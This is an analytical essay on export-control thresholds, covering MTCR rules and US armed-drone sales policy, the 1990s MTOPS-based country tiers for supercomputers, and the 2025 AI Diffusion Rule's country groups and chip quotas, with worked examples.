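*Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) examined whether these cases were part of a pattern, using data on which countries pursued or obtained armed drones from 1994 to 2019. Security threats such as terrorism and a desire for status both helped predict which countries did so. Until 2010, whether a country was a democracy made no significant difference. From 2011, non-democracies were significantly more likely both to seek armed drones and to get them, a change the paper attributes to China's entry into the market.

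*China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (2020) reports that three countries had armed drones before 2011 and 18 more obtained them by 2019. Eleven of the 18 bought from China, and nine of those 11 were non-democracies when they first acquired the drones. The United States exported armed drones only to France in that period. Horowitz and colleagues estimate that non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones and, according to ThePrint's account of the study, more than four times as likely to pursue them. Demand alone would not obviously produce the difference between those ratios, which fits their explanation that non-democracies also found armed drones easier to get.

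However, the study can't show the effect of American refusals. Washington turned down governments partly because of how they might use the weapons, and some of those governments had wars to fight and plenty of money, so they would have looked hard for another seller anyway. Drone technology also matured after 2010, just as China began to sell. And the dataset records whether a country has armed drones but not how good they are, so a refusal that left a buyer with a worse drone would count as a complete failure.

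Studies of ballistic missiles have the same weakness. Knox (2017), in a University of Pennsylvania student paper, listed every ballistic missile that any country had as of May 2017, traced their spread by region and over time, and concluded that the regime had slowed it. But the regime began just before the Cold War ended, and we can't observe how missiles would have spread if only one of the two had happened.

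It is also unclear whether Chinese sellers had to cross the regime's Category I threshold. China claims that its export drones fall just below it, although press and expert reports identify China as a Category I exporter. Turkey, a regime member, had great success with the Bayraktar TB2, an armed drone whose total take-off weight of about 700 kg keeps its payload well below 500 kg. The presumption of denial held back Reaper exports, but it did not stop American firms from building and selling a small armed drone of their own.

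### The speed limit of July 2020

American officials first tried to change the rule itself. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) dates the first US paper on the subject to the regime's 2017 plenary. A formal proposal in March 2018 would have moved drones below a certain maximum speed into Category II, while leaving cruise missiles where they were. The Americans revised the proposal repeatedly, but after more than two years the members still had no consensus.

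On 24 July 2020 the Trump administration, acting alone, announced that the President would "invoke our national discretion" to treat a selected group of Category I drones as Category II if they could not fly faster than 800 km/h. *Trump Administration Approves Updated Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Export Policy* (Ortagus 2020), from the State Department, gives the same limit. The Reaper's top speed is well below it. The Commerce Department changed its licensing rules to match in January 2021, and the Biden administration kept the policy.

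Christopher Ford, the assistant secretary of state who had led the talks, argued that this still complied with the Guidelines. The Guidelines let each government decide when a case is exceptional enough to approve, and in the text that New Paradigms Forum published, Ford presented the speed limit as the first clear account of when the presumption "can be overcome". But the Guidelines allow Category I exports only on rare occasions, and a standing exception for a whole class of aircraft is hard to call rare, though it might be sensible. Close allies had asked Washington not to do it. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a think tank, described "great and widespread opposition" among them in Shephard Media's *Allies remonstrated with US on new UAV export policy*.

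The change did little to increase American sales at first. The *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, records 69 sales of armed drones by China, Turkey and the United States between 2018 and September 2023. Turkey made 65 percent of them, China 26 percent and the United States 8 percent, which is five or six sales. Price, delivery times and the conditions Washington attaches to its weapons probably also affected sales.

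### From missile rules to fighter-jet rules

The State Department went further on 15 September 2025, announcing that it would handle requests for drones much as it handles requests for crewed fighter jets, case by case and under its general policy on conventional arms, according to a fact sheet that the Congressional Research Service quotes. The speed limit had moved some drones between the missile regime's categories but kept the categories themselves. Under the new policy, officials start from the rules for aircraft such as the F-16, which the regime has never covered.

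According to Reuters (2025), the decision made it possible for Saudi Arabia to buy the more than 100 MQ-9s it had requested that spring. However, both Reuters and Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, note that Washington was still withholding large drones from Ukraine for fear that Russia might capture the technology. Even with the presumption relaxed, officials could still refuse particular buyers for other reasons.

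In 2026 BIS eased its controls on civilian drones. Its January rule (Federal Register, 2026) lets exporters send certain long-range cargo and crop-spraying drones to close partners under a licence exception, unless the aircraft can carry 500 kg for 300 km. BIS expected the changes to reduce licence applications by only about 30 a year. In August, BIS's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026) took effect as a final rule. It raised the threshold for one set of national security controls from 30 minutes of flight to three hours, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Further Eases Export Controls for Drones* (2026). The law firm Steptoe cites wide availability from foreign makers as one reason for the change. China then revised its own drone controls, effective 18 November, and *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026) reports that they also use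 a three-hour threshold.

Meanwhile the drone trade has moved towards smaller weapons. *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran's went to Russia* (Udinmwen, 2026) cites figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that attribute 86 percent of military drone exports in recent years to the United States and Iran. Washington was withholding large drones from Ukraine, so most of the American exports were presumably small, including the Switchblade, which destroys itself on its target. Category I was never meant to cover weapons that small.

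### Updating the line, or yielding to competition

The technical case for calling these changes an update is fairly strong. A fighter jet can carry a nuclear bomb further and faster than a Reaper can, yet the regime exempts it. Slow drones are also easy to shoot down, and RAND reports from 2014 and 2018 played down the danger that drones would spread weapons of mass destruction. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* welcomed the 2020 change but considered it too small, because the conditions of 1987 had largely disappeared. The Washington Institute's *How Washington's Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality* welcomed the 2025 change but called for new non-proliferation standards and safeguards to accompany it.

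Officials' own explanations support the less flattering reading, because they focus on competition with other suppliers and have little to do with whether a Reaper could deliver a nuclear weapon. In 2020 the White House complained that the old standards gave "an unfair advantage" to countries outside the regime. In 2025 an American official told Reuters that the United States would become "the premier drone provider instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China".

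Both readings are partly right, but the 2025 policy looks much more like a presumption giving way because rivals were selling. The 2020 policy followed a real attempt to persuade other governments, and it had a physical threshold that they could check and copy. The 2025 policy has no comparable threshold, and a large order was already waiting when it was adopted.

Van Diepen warned in 2018 that easier rules for drones could become a precedent for conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles. He was thinking of a decision by the whole regime. The regime has made no such decision, but the American guidance of January 2025 extended the new flexibility to certain Category I missiles for selected partners.

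The regime's decision rules help explain this pattern. All 35 members must agree to change the list, but each government decides for itself how to apply it. The threshold of 500 kg and 300 km has therefore survived, and a government that finds it inconvenient can reinterpret it without leaving the regime. That flexibility may have kept the United States from abandoning the regime, but it also makes American objections to other members' sales less convincing. If Russia, a member, sold Iran rocket stages for a "space launcher" and cited its national discretion, Washington would have to argue that Russia's use of discretion was illegitimate and its own was not.

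## Country tiers for supercomputers from 1995

The United States was much less successful with a threshold for fast computers than with the one for missiles. On 6 October 1995 President Clinton announced a scheme that sorted countries into four groups and limited the speed of computer most of them could buy without a licence. By January 2002 the limit for Russia and China was 27 times as high as in 1995, and the Clinton White House had said it would prefer to remove most of the controls.

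Before the reform, American firms generally needed a licence to export any computer faster than 1,500 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). MTOPS, much like the TPP now used for AI chips, is a peak rate that the maker calculates with a formula that adjusts for the length of the numbers involved. Clinton's spokesman Mike McCurry said "London is not like dealing with Baghdad" to justify treating countries differently, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton to Ease Export Rules on Computers*.

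### The four groups

The White House fact sheet of 6 October, *Export Controls on Computers*, called the groups A to D. The Bureau of Export Administration (later BIS) renamed them Computer Tiers 1 to 4 in its *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations*, which took effect in January 1996. The country counts below come from GAO, then called the General Accounting Office.

| Tier | Countries | Ceiling without an individual licence, January 1996 |
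|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Mexico and Australia | None |
| 2 | 106, including Latin America, South Korea, Southeast Asia, Poland, Hungary and South Africa | 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and the rest of the Middle East | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| 4 | 7: Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria | Virtual embargo |

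Officials assigned each country to a tier using six criteria: its weapons programmes, its membership of regimes such as the MTCR, the quality of its export controls, its relations with the United States, any UN sanctions and its licensing history. Israel was presumably in Tier 3 with Russia and China because of its weapons programmes, since its relations with Washington were close. Tier 3 limits also depended on the buyer, so a university in Beijing could buy a machine three times as fast as an army institute could.

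### Useful for weapons, or too common to control

Clinton (1995) argued in *Statement on Reform of Computer Export Controls* that controls should cover exports that matter for national security and are not so widely available that controls fail. For computers, both conditions depend on speed. Controls can do some good only on machines that are fast enough to be useful for weapons work and faster than those too common to track.

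The figures came mainly from a Stanford University study that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned. The study concluded that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable and that machines of up to 7,000 would be by 1997. It also found many American national security programs running at about 7,000 MTOPS, and at 10,000 or more. This left a fairly narrow band to control, and the band was bound to shrink because common computers get faster every year while a given weapons calculation needs the same amount of arithmetic.

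When GAO reviewed the study in 1998, it found little evidence behind either speed. The study counted a machine as hard to track once between 200 and several thousand units had been sold. It assumed a model became uncontrollable after two years on open sale, partly because makers lose track of machines that customers replace. It had no good data on how other countries used fast computers, so it described American military uses instead. Officials could not explain why the military ceiling in tier 3 was 2,000 MTOPS when the study put the uncontrollable level at more than twice that. GAO later testified that neither law nor regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable."

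How fast a computer must be to help a weapons programme also depends on the buyer. The Energy Department concluded in June 1998 that fast computers could help China's nuclear programme most, especially under a ban on nuclear tests. India and Pakistan had just collected data from their own tests, so they could probably make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS than before. A new nuclear state designing a simple bomb could manage with personal computers. These differences support grading by destination, but computers in much of the range that mattered for India and Pakistan were already too common to control.

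### How fast the ceilings rose

| Announced | Tier 3 ceiling for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Months since last change | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | | |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 45 | 1.8 times |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 7 | 1.6 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 6 | 1.4 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 5 | 3.0 times |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 12 | 2.2 times |

The regulations followed after a delay, which was longest for the last increase. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of the Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Items Revisions*, from March 2002, still lists 85,000. The separate military ceiling rose to 6,500 in January 2000 and ended that October. In the bureau's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), officials explained that the split had been based on four-processor machines being easier to get than eight-processor ones, and that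 this was no longer true.

Over the whole period, the ceiling doubled about every 16 months on average. Until July 1999 it rose at a rate that would have taken about four and a half years to double it, but after that it doubled every seven or eight months.

Processors improved faster than the ceiling rose for much of this time. GAO rated a personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip at 408 MTOPS in 1998, twice the 195 MTOPS threshold for a "supercomputer" until early 1994. The trade journalist Jones gave the Pentium III a rating of 1,300 in 1999. By August 2000 the fastest mass-market chips reached 3,000 to 4,000, and the industry expected one of 6,100 that autumn. That would be a fifteenfold rise in about two years, while the tier 3 ceiling rose fourfold. Some of the rise came from the formula, which counted new multimedia instructions that did little for scientific work.

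The number of common chips needed to reach the ceiling fell from 17 of those Pentium IIs in 1998 to nine or ten Pentium IIIs in mid-1999, and to only five of the newest chips at the end of 2000. Raising the ceiling to 85,000 in January 2001 brought the number back up to 14.

By August 2000 officials were setting the ceiling almost entirely by what was about to go on sale. They chose 28,000 MTOPS that month because manufacturers expected to be widely selling a 26,000 MTOPS machine early the next year. The law also required the President to tell Congress about every military use of machines up to the new ceiling. In December 2000 GAO found that the President's report listed only 22 such uses, while an earlier study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had listed 172.

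### Ten days' notice to the government

The 1996 rules left exporters to decide whether a tier 3 customer was civilian or military, which is hard for a seller to determine. GAO reported that in 1997 several fast computers went without licences to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military user in China. One Russian laboratory received 17 machines. An IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty to 17 counts of breaking export laws and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

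Congress responded in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998, which Clinton signed in November 1997. The procedure, set out in the Federal Register (1998), applied to any computer between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS going to tier 3:

- The exporter sent the bureau a notice with the same details as a licence application.
- Within 24 hours the bureau passed it to the Defense, Energy and State Departments and the arms control agency.
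- If any of them objected within ten days, the notice became a licence application.
- If none did, the exporter could ship on the eleventh day, and had to report the shipment within 30 days so that officials could check on the machine later.

This returned the decision to people with access to intelligence about the buyer. But the act also made the system slower to adjust. The President had to report to Congress and wait 180 days before raising the notification level, and 120 days before moving a country out of tier 3. On 1 July 1999 Clinton's chief of staff, John Podesta, told reporters that a laptop costing a few thousand dollars would exceed 2,000 MTOPS by that autumn. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) raised the notification level to 6,500 MTOPS, but the change could not take effect until 23 January 2000. For a few months,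 an American firm would have had to give the government ten days' notice before selling such a laptop to a civilian buyer in a tier 3 country such as Israel.

Congress later shortened the 180-day wait to 60 days. The notices ended in March 2001, when the notification level rose to the licensing ceiling, leaving no range in which an export required only notice.

### Many small machines in place of a large one

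A cluster is a group of ordinary computers joined by a network. Software divides a calculation into parts, and each computer works on its own part, exchanging results with the others as it goes. By May 1999 the Commerce Department's technical advisers knew of clusters built from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, more than the tier 3 ceiling would allow even after its next three increases.

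An Indian laboratory that wanted that much computing power at the end of 2000 might have reached it by clustering machines rated below the ceiling of 28,000 MTOPS. A four-processor machine with the newest chips was rated at about 24,000 MTOPS, so three had a combined rating of about 72,000. A real cluster loses time passing data between machines, and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that commercial clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. At that rate, nine machines might have been enough. Livermore estimated that clustering added 10 to 30 percent to the price of the computers.

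The ceiling applied to each machine, and the scheme did not limit how many a buyer could have. The AI Diffusion Rule's quotas, by contrast, would have counted total computing power. According to GAO's sales figures, the 3,967 high-performance computers that American firms exported between January 1996 and September 1997 had the combined rating of about 37,000 Pentium II computers. The White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (2000) noted that manufacturers were selling millions of ordinary servers and workstations every year.

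GAO concluded in December 2000 that the control system was "ineffective" because it could not stop countries of concern from building clusters. It also reported that government and industry experts widely agreed that MTOPS was out of date. The measure depended heavily on a chip's clock rate and did not account for how quickly data moved between processors and memory, which often determines how fast a real program runs.

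Officials at Los Alamos told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build, because staff had to do by hand much of what a vendor's software would do on a commercial supercomputer. This was less of an obstacle in countries with plenty of cheap skilled labour, such as China and India. Clusters were also poorly suited to calculations that cannot be divided into parts that run at the same time. A Defense Department official thought the specialised machines for these calculations were still worth controlling, and industry experts estimated the total market for them at about 300 machines a year.

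The White House's *Export Controls on High Performance Computers* (2001) went further than GAO's report of three weeks earlier, stating that the administration now saw "no meaningful or effective control measures" for computer hardware that would deal with clustering and the growth of the market. The administration wanted to remove most of the controls, including those on tier 3, but the 1998 act required it to keep using MTOPS. It therefore raised the ceiling to 85,000 MTOPS and asked Congress to repeal parts of the act. GAO largely agreed that the controls were failing, but objected that the government was loosening them when it had still not worked out what the extra computing power would do for foreign militaries.

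### What the tiers did well

An exporter could look up a country, calculate a machine's rating and usually know at once whether it needed a licence. The Commerce Department approved 395 licences for these computers in fiscal 1995 and only 42 in fiscal 1997, while recorded exports rose from about 300 machines to more than 3,300. It was harder to predict how the rules would change. CCIA (2000), a computer industry association, welcomed one increase in the performance threshold as a "temporary reprieve".

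The scheme also gave the government a record of sales, one of its stated aims. Exporters had to log the date, buyer, speed, use and value of every shipment of 2,000 MTOPS or more. From these records, GAO reported that only 220 of the 3,967 machines went to tier 3 countries, including 77 to China, 48 to Israel, 28 to Russia and 19 to India. But some firms named a reseller as the final user, and one gave the end use of several computers as "resale". Inspectors who visited a computer could confirm that it was there but not what it was calculating, and China did not allow such visits before 1998.

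The ceilings probably had some effect in the early years. GAO found in 1998 that tier 3 countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign makers without restrictions, because American firms dominated the market and Japan and Germany had similar controls. Russia, China and India could build only small numbers of weaker machines. GAO also asked the agencies for evidence that any country of concern had secretly upgraded an American computer past its ceiling, and they provided none. That is weak evidence that no country had, since an upgrade would have been hard to detect. Still, the controls may well have been worth having until clustering became easy.

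### What replaced MTOPS

In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinates controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, agreed on a new measure of computer performance, adjusted peak performance. The United States adopted it in April 2006 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The measure counts only 64-bit arithmetic, the kind most scientific simulations use. It multiplies the peak rate by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a row of numbers, and by 0.3 for other processors. The result is in weighted teraflops, or trillions of weighted operations per second.

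The new control level was 0.75 weighted teraflops. An ordinary machine reached it at a peak of 2.5 trillion operations per second, and a vector machine at about 0.83 trillion. The aim was to control specialised supercomputers and decontrol common hardware. BIS chose the level partly because China already had clusters on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers. The formula left out low-precision arithmetic, which BIS thought had inflated the old ratings. AI chips now depend on it, and TPP counts it.

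The number of country tiers fell from four to two between 2001 and 2006. In January 2001 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) merged tier 2 into tier 1, which let Hong Kong buy a computer of any speed without an individual licence, while mainland China had a ceiling of 85,000 MTOPS. In 2006 BIS dropped the tier 4 label and named the countries instead, leaving tiers 1 and 3 in the regulations. Several countries also moved to less restrictive tiers, including Poland and Brazil in 1999 and Bulgaria in 2006. A BIS rule quoted in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* shows that in 2011 the President was still reporting to Congress under the 1998 act whenever the level for computers went up.

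## Country groups and chip quotas in the AI Diffusion Rule

When BIS graded countries again in January 2025, it limited total computing power, which the supercomputer tiers had not capped. Most buyers could have bought the fastest chips, but quotas would have limited how much computing power companies and countries could accumulate. Officials can't enforce such a limit without knowing about nearly every sale, so BIS began by requiring a licence for all of them.

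### A licence requirement for every country

Until then, the H100 and other top AI chips had needed a licence only for certain destinations and buyers. In October 2023 BIS had extended the requirement beyond China to more countries, including some in the Middle East and Central Asia, and to any company headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, wherever it took delivery. A Polish university could still buy H100s without a licence, and BIS might never have learned of the sale.

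The AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export the most advanced chips to any recipient in any country. Officials wanted to know where these chips went and who used them. They also cited reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries where no licence was needed.

A universal licence requirement also gave BIS bargaining power. Officials planned to allow many sales under licence exceptions that required certificates, reports and promises. BIS estimated that the whole rule would add only about 800 submissions to its workload.

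Some chips stayed outside the quotas. Less powerful ones such as Nvidia's H20 did not count, according to the research firm Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). Fast chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres could be exported without a licence to any country except Macau and those under arms embargoes. Private firms outside those countries could also receive chips to develop, assemble or store, which kept factories supplied. These firms had to log incoming and outgoing chips and could not use them to train AI models.

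The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters had until 15 May to comply, and data centres had until January 2026 to meet some of the security conditions. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, so the quotas never stopped a shipment.

### Who went into which group

The favoured list consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. These are the first-tier countries. BIS gave two criteria for choosing them:

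- "the government has implemented measures to prevent diversion of advanced technologies";
- the country has "an ecosystem that will enable and encourage firms to use advanced AI models" in ways that serve the shared security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its partners.

A foreign government could have improved its diversion controls, but it would have had more trouble with the "ecosystem" criterion, which BIS did not define consistently. BIS gave the same list of countries when it explained its controls on AI models in the same document, but there it described the second criterion in terms of economic benefits.

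BIS did not explain its choices country by country, so outsiders had to infer why some close allies, including NATO members Poland, the Baltic states, Greece and Portugal, were not on the list. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* infers that Washington wanted partners whose re-export controls and enforcement closely matched its own. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) similarly concludes that the United States believed the omitted countries had not yet adopted comparable controls on chips and computing power. This is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't explain why there was no set procedure for a government that tightened its controls to join the list. CSIS recommended that Washington create one, or at least add an intermediate tier.

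The third tier consisted of Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries. BIS kept its existing rules for them, including the presumption of denial for the most advanced chips. The group includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. But BIS used a list that also serves other purposes, and according to Gibson Dunn, it includes Haiti, Lebanon and Cyprus, an EU member.

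Every other country was in the second tier. India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland were there, and so was Yemen.

### The headquarters test

A company kept its home country's tier when it built abroad. It could buy chips without a licence in a first-tier country only if it and its ultimate parent company were both headquartered in the first tier. BIS wanted to keep a company based in a restricted country from ordering chips as a German buyer by setting up a subsidiary in Frankfurt.

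Suppose three companies each want to build a data centre in France and another in Malaysia, a second-tier country:

| Headquarters of the ultimate parent | Site in France | Site in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| France | No licence needed, after a one-time certificate | Small orders, a licence, or validated end user status |
| United Arab Emirates | Small orders, a licence, or validated end user status | The same |
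| China | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

The rule's drafting leaves the treatment of the Emirati company's French site unclear. One paragraph of the regulation, reproduced in the online archive behind AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), gives a presumption of approval to any application for a site in a first-tier country. The next paragraph applies a quota to any company headquartered in a second-tier country. Both paragraphs cover the French site. If the quota did apply, it is also unclear which country's quota BIS would have counted the chips against, since France had none.

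Even a French company buying chips for a site in France would have had to sign a certificate. It would have had to promise not to pass the chips to companies from outside the first tier, and not to rent such companies enough computing power to train a model above the threshold for BIS's model weight controls. The seller would have had to send the certificate to BIS only if the buyer was receiving at least 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s. The White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) exaggerated only slightly in stating that "no restrictions apply" to first-tier sales.

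### Small orders

Buyers in second-tier countries had several ways to get chips. The one with the lowest limit was a licence exception for up to 26.9 million TPP per recipient per calendar year. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit was equivalent to 1,699 H100s a year, or about 5,100 from 2025 to 2027. BIS considered this well below the amount needed to train one of the most advanced models. According to the White House, the overwhelming majority of chip orders were small enough to qualify, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organisations.

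The buyer had to certify that it had not already used up its limit, counting shipments from every seller. The seller had to send BIS a copy of the certification within 30 days of shipping and notify BIS in advance of any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, roughly 200 H100s. Sales through distributors did not qualify.

BIS applied the limit to the ultimate parent company that owned the chips, so a conglomerate with forty subsidiaries had one allowance of 1,699 H100s a year. Unrelated companies each had their own allowance, and small orders did not count against the national quota. Thirty independent companies in one country, each buying up to the limit, could together have imported more in a single year than that country's whole quota for three years. Few countries have thirty companies that each want 1,700 H100s, but anyone who could hide the common ownership of several shell companies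 would have gained a lot by doing so.

### The country allocation

For larger orders, a buyer could apply for an ordinary licence. Each second-tier country had an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 49,900 H100s. Officials would apply a presumption of approval until the licences granted for that country reached the allocation. After that they would apply what BIS called a policy of denial, which is stricter than the "presumption of denial" in Gibson Dunn's summary.

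The allocation was the same for every country, so India and Luxembourg could each have had 49,900 H100s. It was a single amount for the whole period, and a country that used all of it in 2025 would have had to wait until 2028. CSIS described access as first come, first served, and expected governments to decide which of their own projects should have priority. To keep companies from reserving quota they did not immediately need, BIS required every applicant to attach a purchase order, and generally limited the licence to the quantity on that order and to one year.

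A government could get its country's allocation raised to up to double, or 1.58 billion TPP (about 99,800 H100s), by assuring Washington that it would protect the chips. The White House said these arrangements would align the country's policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States. BIS reserved a place in the regulation to list qualifying countries but listed none when it published the rule.

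BIS wrote that the allocation would let second-tier countries develop any AI model short of the frontier, but at first it might have let them do more. At their theoretical peak, 50,000 H100s can perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for BIS's controls on model weights, in about 23 days. At 40 percent of peak, which is plausible for a large training run, they need about 58 days. A single buyer who obtained the whole allocation early in 2025 would therefore have had enough computing power to train a model of the size BIS was trying to control. The allocation would have held countries back mainly in later years, as leading developers moved to much larger clusters.

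The quota is measured in TPP, which accounts for chip speed, so it allows fewer chips as they get faster. CSIS calculates that an allocation of 50,000 H100s would cover only about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or 13,000 of the later GB300, and describes the quota as shrinking. Those 13,000 chips would do about as much computing as the 50,000 H100s, but a fixed quota does fall behind the frontier, where developers can buy more of the new chips every year.

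### National validated end users

A company that wanted more chips than an ordinary licence allowed could apply to become a national validated end user. Each approval covered one company in one country, so a company with data centres in Brazil and Chile would have needed two approvals and had a quota in each country.

These quotas rose every quarter until 2027. They were cumulative totals, so a company that had 40,000 H100s in early 2025 could add 20,000 in the second quarter.

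| Period | Quota per company per country (TPP) | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633,000,000 | 39,982 |
| Second quarter | 949,500,000 | 59,973 |
| Third quarter | 1,266,000,000 | 79,965 |
| Fourth quarter | 1,582,500,000 | 99,955 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899,000,000 | 119,946 |
| Second quarter | 2,690,250,000 | 169,924 |
| Third quarter | 3,481,500,000 | 219,902 |
| Fourth quarter | 4,272,750,000 | 269,880 |
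| 2027, all year | 5,064,000,000 | 319,858 |

The odd-looking TPP figures evidently represent round numbers of H100s. Dividing 633 million by 40,000 gives 15,825, which is within a few units of the H100's TPP, and dividing the last figure by 15,825 gives exactly 320,000.

Chips bought by a company with national validated status did not count against its country's allocation, and several companies could hold that status in the same country. By 2027 one such company could have had more than six times as much computing power as all the ordinary licence holders in its country combined.

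In return, the company had to accept a long list of conditions, which run to several pages in AGORA's copy of the regulation. Among other things, it had to:

- meet the security standard that the American government sets for cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data, with an outside assessor checking every year;
- have guards patrolling at all hours, or perimeter sensors with a response within 15 minutes, and no windows in the core server areas;
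- stop depending on advanced AI chips and networking equipment made by companies from third-tier countries, which in practice mostly meant Chinese equipment;
- have no ties to the foreign military and military-intelligence bodies that BIS restricts;
- give BIS a list of its customers, account for its chips twice a year and let officials inspect its records on site;
- refrain from training models above the weight-control threshold in a second-tier country, or for a customer based in one, unless BIS agreed.

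The regulation is unclear about whether the company's government also had to sign an arrangement with the United States. One passage makes such an arrangement a condition of national status, while another says only that the United States may seek one. CSIS read the arrangement as something applicants were "strongly encouraged" to secure. If it was compulsory, a company that met every security standard could still have been denied national status because its government would not sign, and it could have lost that status later if either government withdrew.

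### Twelve months behind the frontier

BIS based the national quotas on a forecast of how large a cluster a developer would need to train the most advanced models over the next three years. It set each quota at roughly the size it expected such training to have required 12 months earlier, a gap it described as "one generation".

If the quota for early 2026 lagged the leading developers' needs by a year, BIS expected them to need about 120,000 H100s in early 2025. The later quotas imply about 270,000 by the end of 2025 and 320,000 at the start of 2026, so BIS expected the necessary cluster to grow almost threefold in a year.

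BIS argued that spreading AI in stages would give people time to understand the risks of each generation of models, and develop safeguards, before the largest clusters and most advanced models spread around the world. A year's delay might be long enough to discover that a new model can help someone build a biological weapon, but it is much less certain that a year is long enough to do anything about it.

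The gap between validated companies in second-tier countries and the frontier would have stayed at 12 months only if BIS's forecast was right. It would have widened if the frontier advanced faster than BIS expected, and narrowed if it advanced more slowly. The quota also stayed level throughout 2027, so the gap would have widened over that year if leading developers kept expanding. BIS promised to review the allocations for later years annually with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense.

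A year's lag in chips could also have meant a longer or shorter lag in models. The quota covered all of a company's top-class chips in the country, including those running models for customers, so the company would usually have had fewer for training than the number in the table. But a company in a second-tier country could have used better algorithms published since the leading developers built their clusters a year earlier.

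### Universal validated end users

Companies from first-tier countries could apply for a more generous status, the universal validated end user. With one approval, a company could build data centres in any country outside the third tier, with no fixed quota and without its chips counting against the host country's allocation. The large American cloud companies were the obvious candidates. BIS aimed to decide complete applications within 30 days, but set no such target for national status.

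The company had to meet similar security conditions and observe limits on location, which BIS expressed as shares of the total computing power that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned:

- at most 25% outside first-tier countries;
- at most 7% in any one country outside the first tier;
- for companies with their headquarters in the United States, at most 50% outside the United States.

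An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 (25%) in second-tier countries, but no more than 70,000 (7%) in any one of them, so it would have needed at least four of them to use its full share. Once it reached the limit in a second-tier country such as Malaysia, it would have had to install about 13 chips elsewhere for each one it added there. A French company would have had the same 25% and 7% limits, but would not have had to keep half its chips in France.

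The law firm Gibson Dunn found no precedent in the export regulations for telling a company where to keep its computing power. Under the limits, every expansion abroad required a larger one in the United States or another first-tier country. The White House said one aim was "keeping frontier training at home".

The limits roughly matched where the industry as a whole already had its chips. CSIS cites figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis showing that more than half of AI data centre capacity was in the United States and more than three quarters was in first-tier countries. Individual companies could still exceed the limits. Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which CSIS expected to take it over the 7% limit.

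### A company that wants 100,000 chips

Take an invented Brazilian cloud company, with Brazilian owners, that wanted 100,000 H100s for a data centre near São Paulo. That is 1.5832 billion TPP. Brazil was a second-tier country, and the company would have had these lawful routes:

| Route | Most it could have obtained | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 1,699 H100s a year | It would have taken 59 years |
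| Ordinary licences | About 49,900 through 2027 | Other Brazilian buyers draw on the same allocation |
| Ordinary licences after Brazil gives assurances | Up to about 99,800 through 2027 | Depends on diplomacy, and leaves nothing for other applicants |
| National validated end user | 99,955 in late 2025, about 120,000 in early 2026 | Security conditions, inspections and a break with Chinese suppliers |
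| Renting from a universal validated end user | No fixed number | Somebody else owns the chips |

Ordinary licences would have covered at most half the chips the company needed. If the Brazilian government had won the maximum increase in its allocation and no other applicant had used any of it first, the company would have been about 200 chips short, which it could have covered with a small order. But a Brazilian government would probably not have wanted one company to take the entire national allocation, so this route was mostly theoretical.

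National status was the realistic way to own 100,000 H100s. The company could have applied early in 2025, installed up to 40,000 as soon as BIS approved it, and added more as the quota rose. The quota for the last quarter of 2025, read literally, would have left it 45 chips short, because BIS based its round figures on a slightly lower TPP per chip. It would have passed 100,000 in January 2026. With a second approval for a site in Chile, it could have reached 100,000 in the second quarter of 2025, when two quotas of 60,000 would have given it 120,000.

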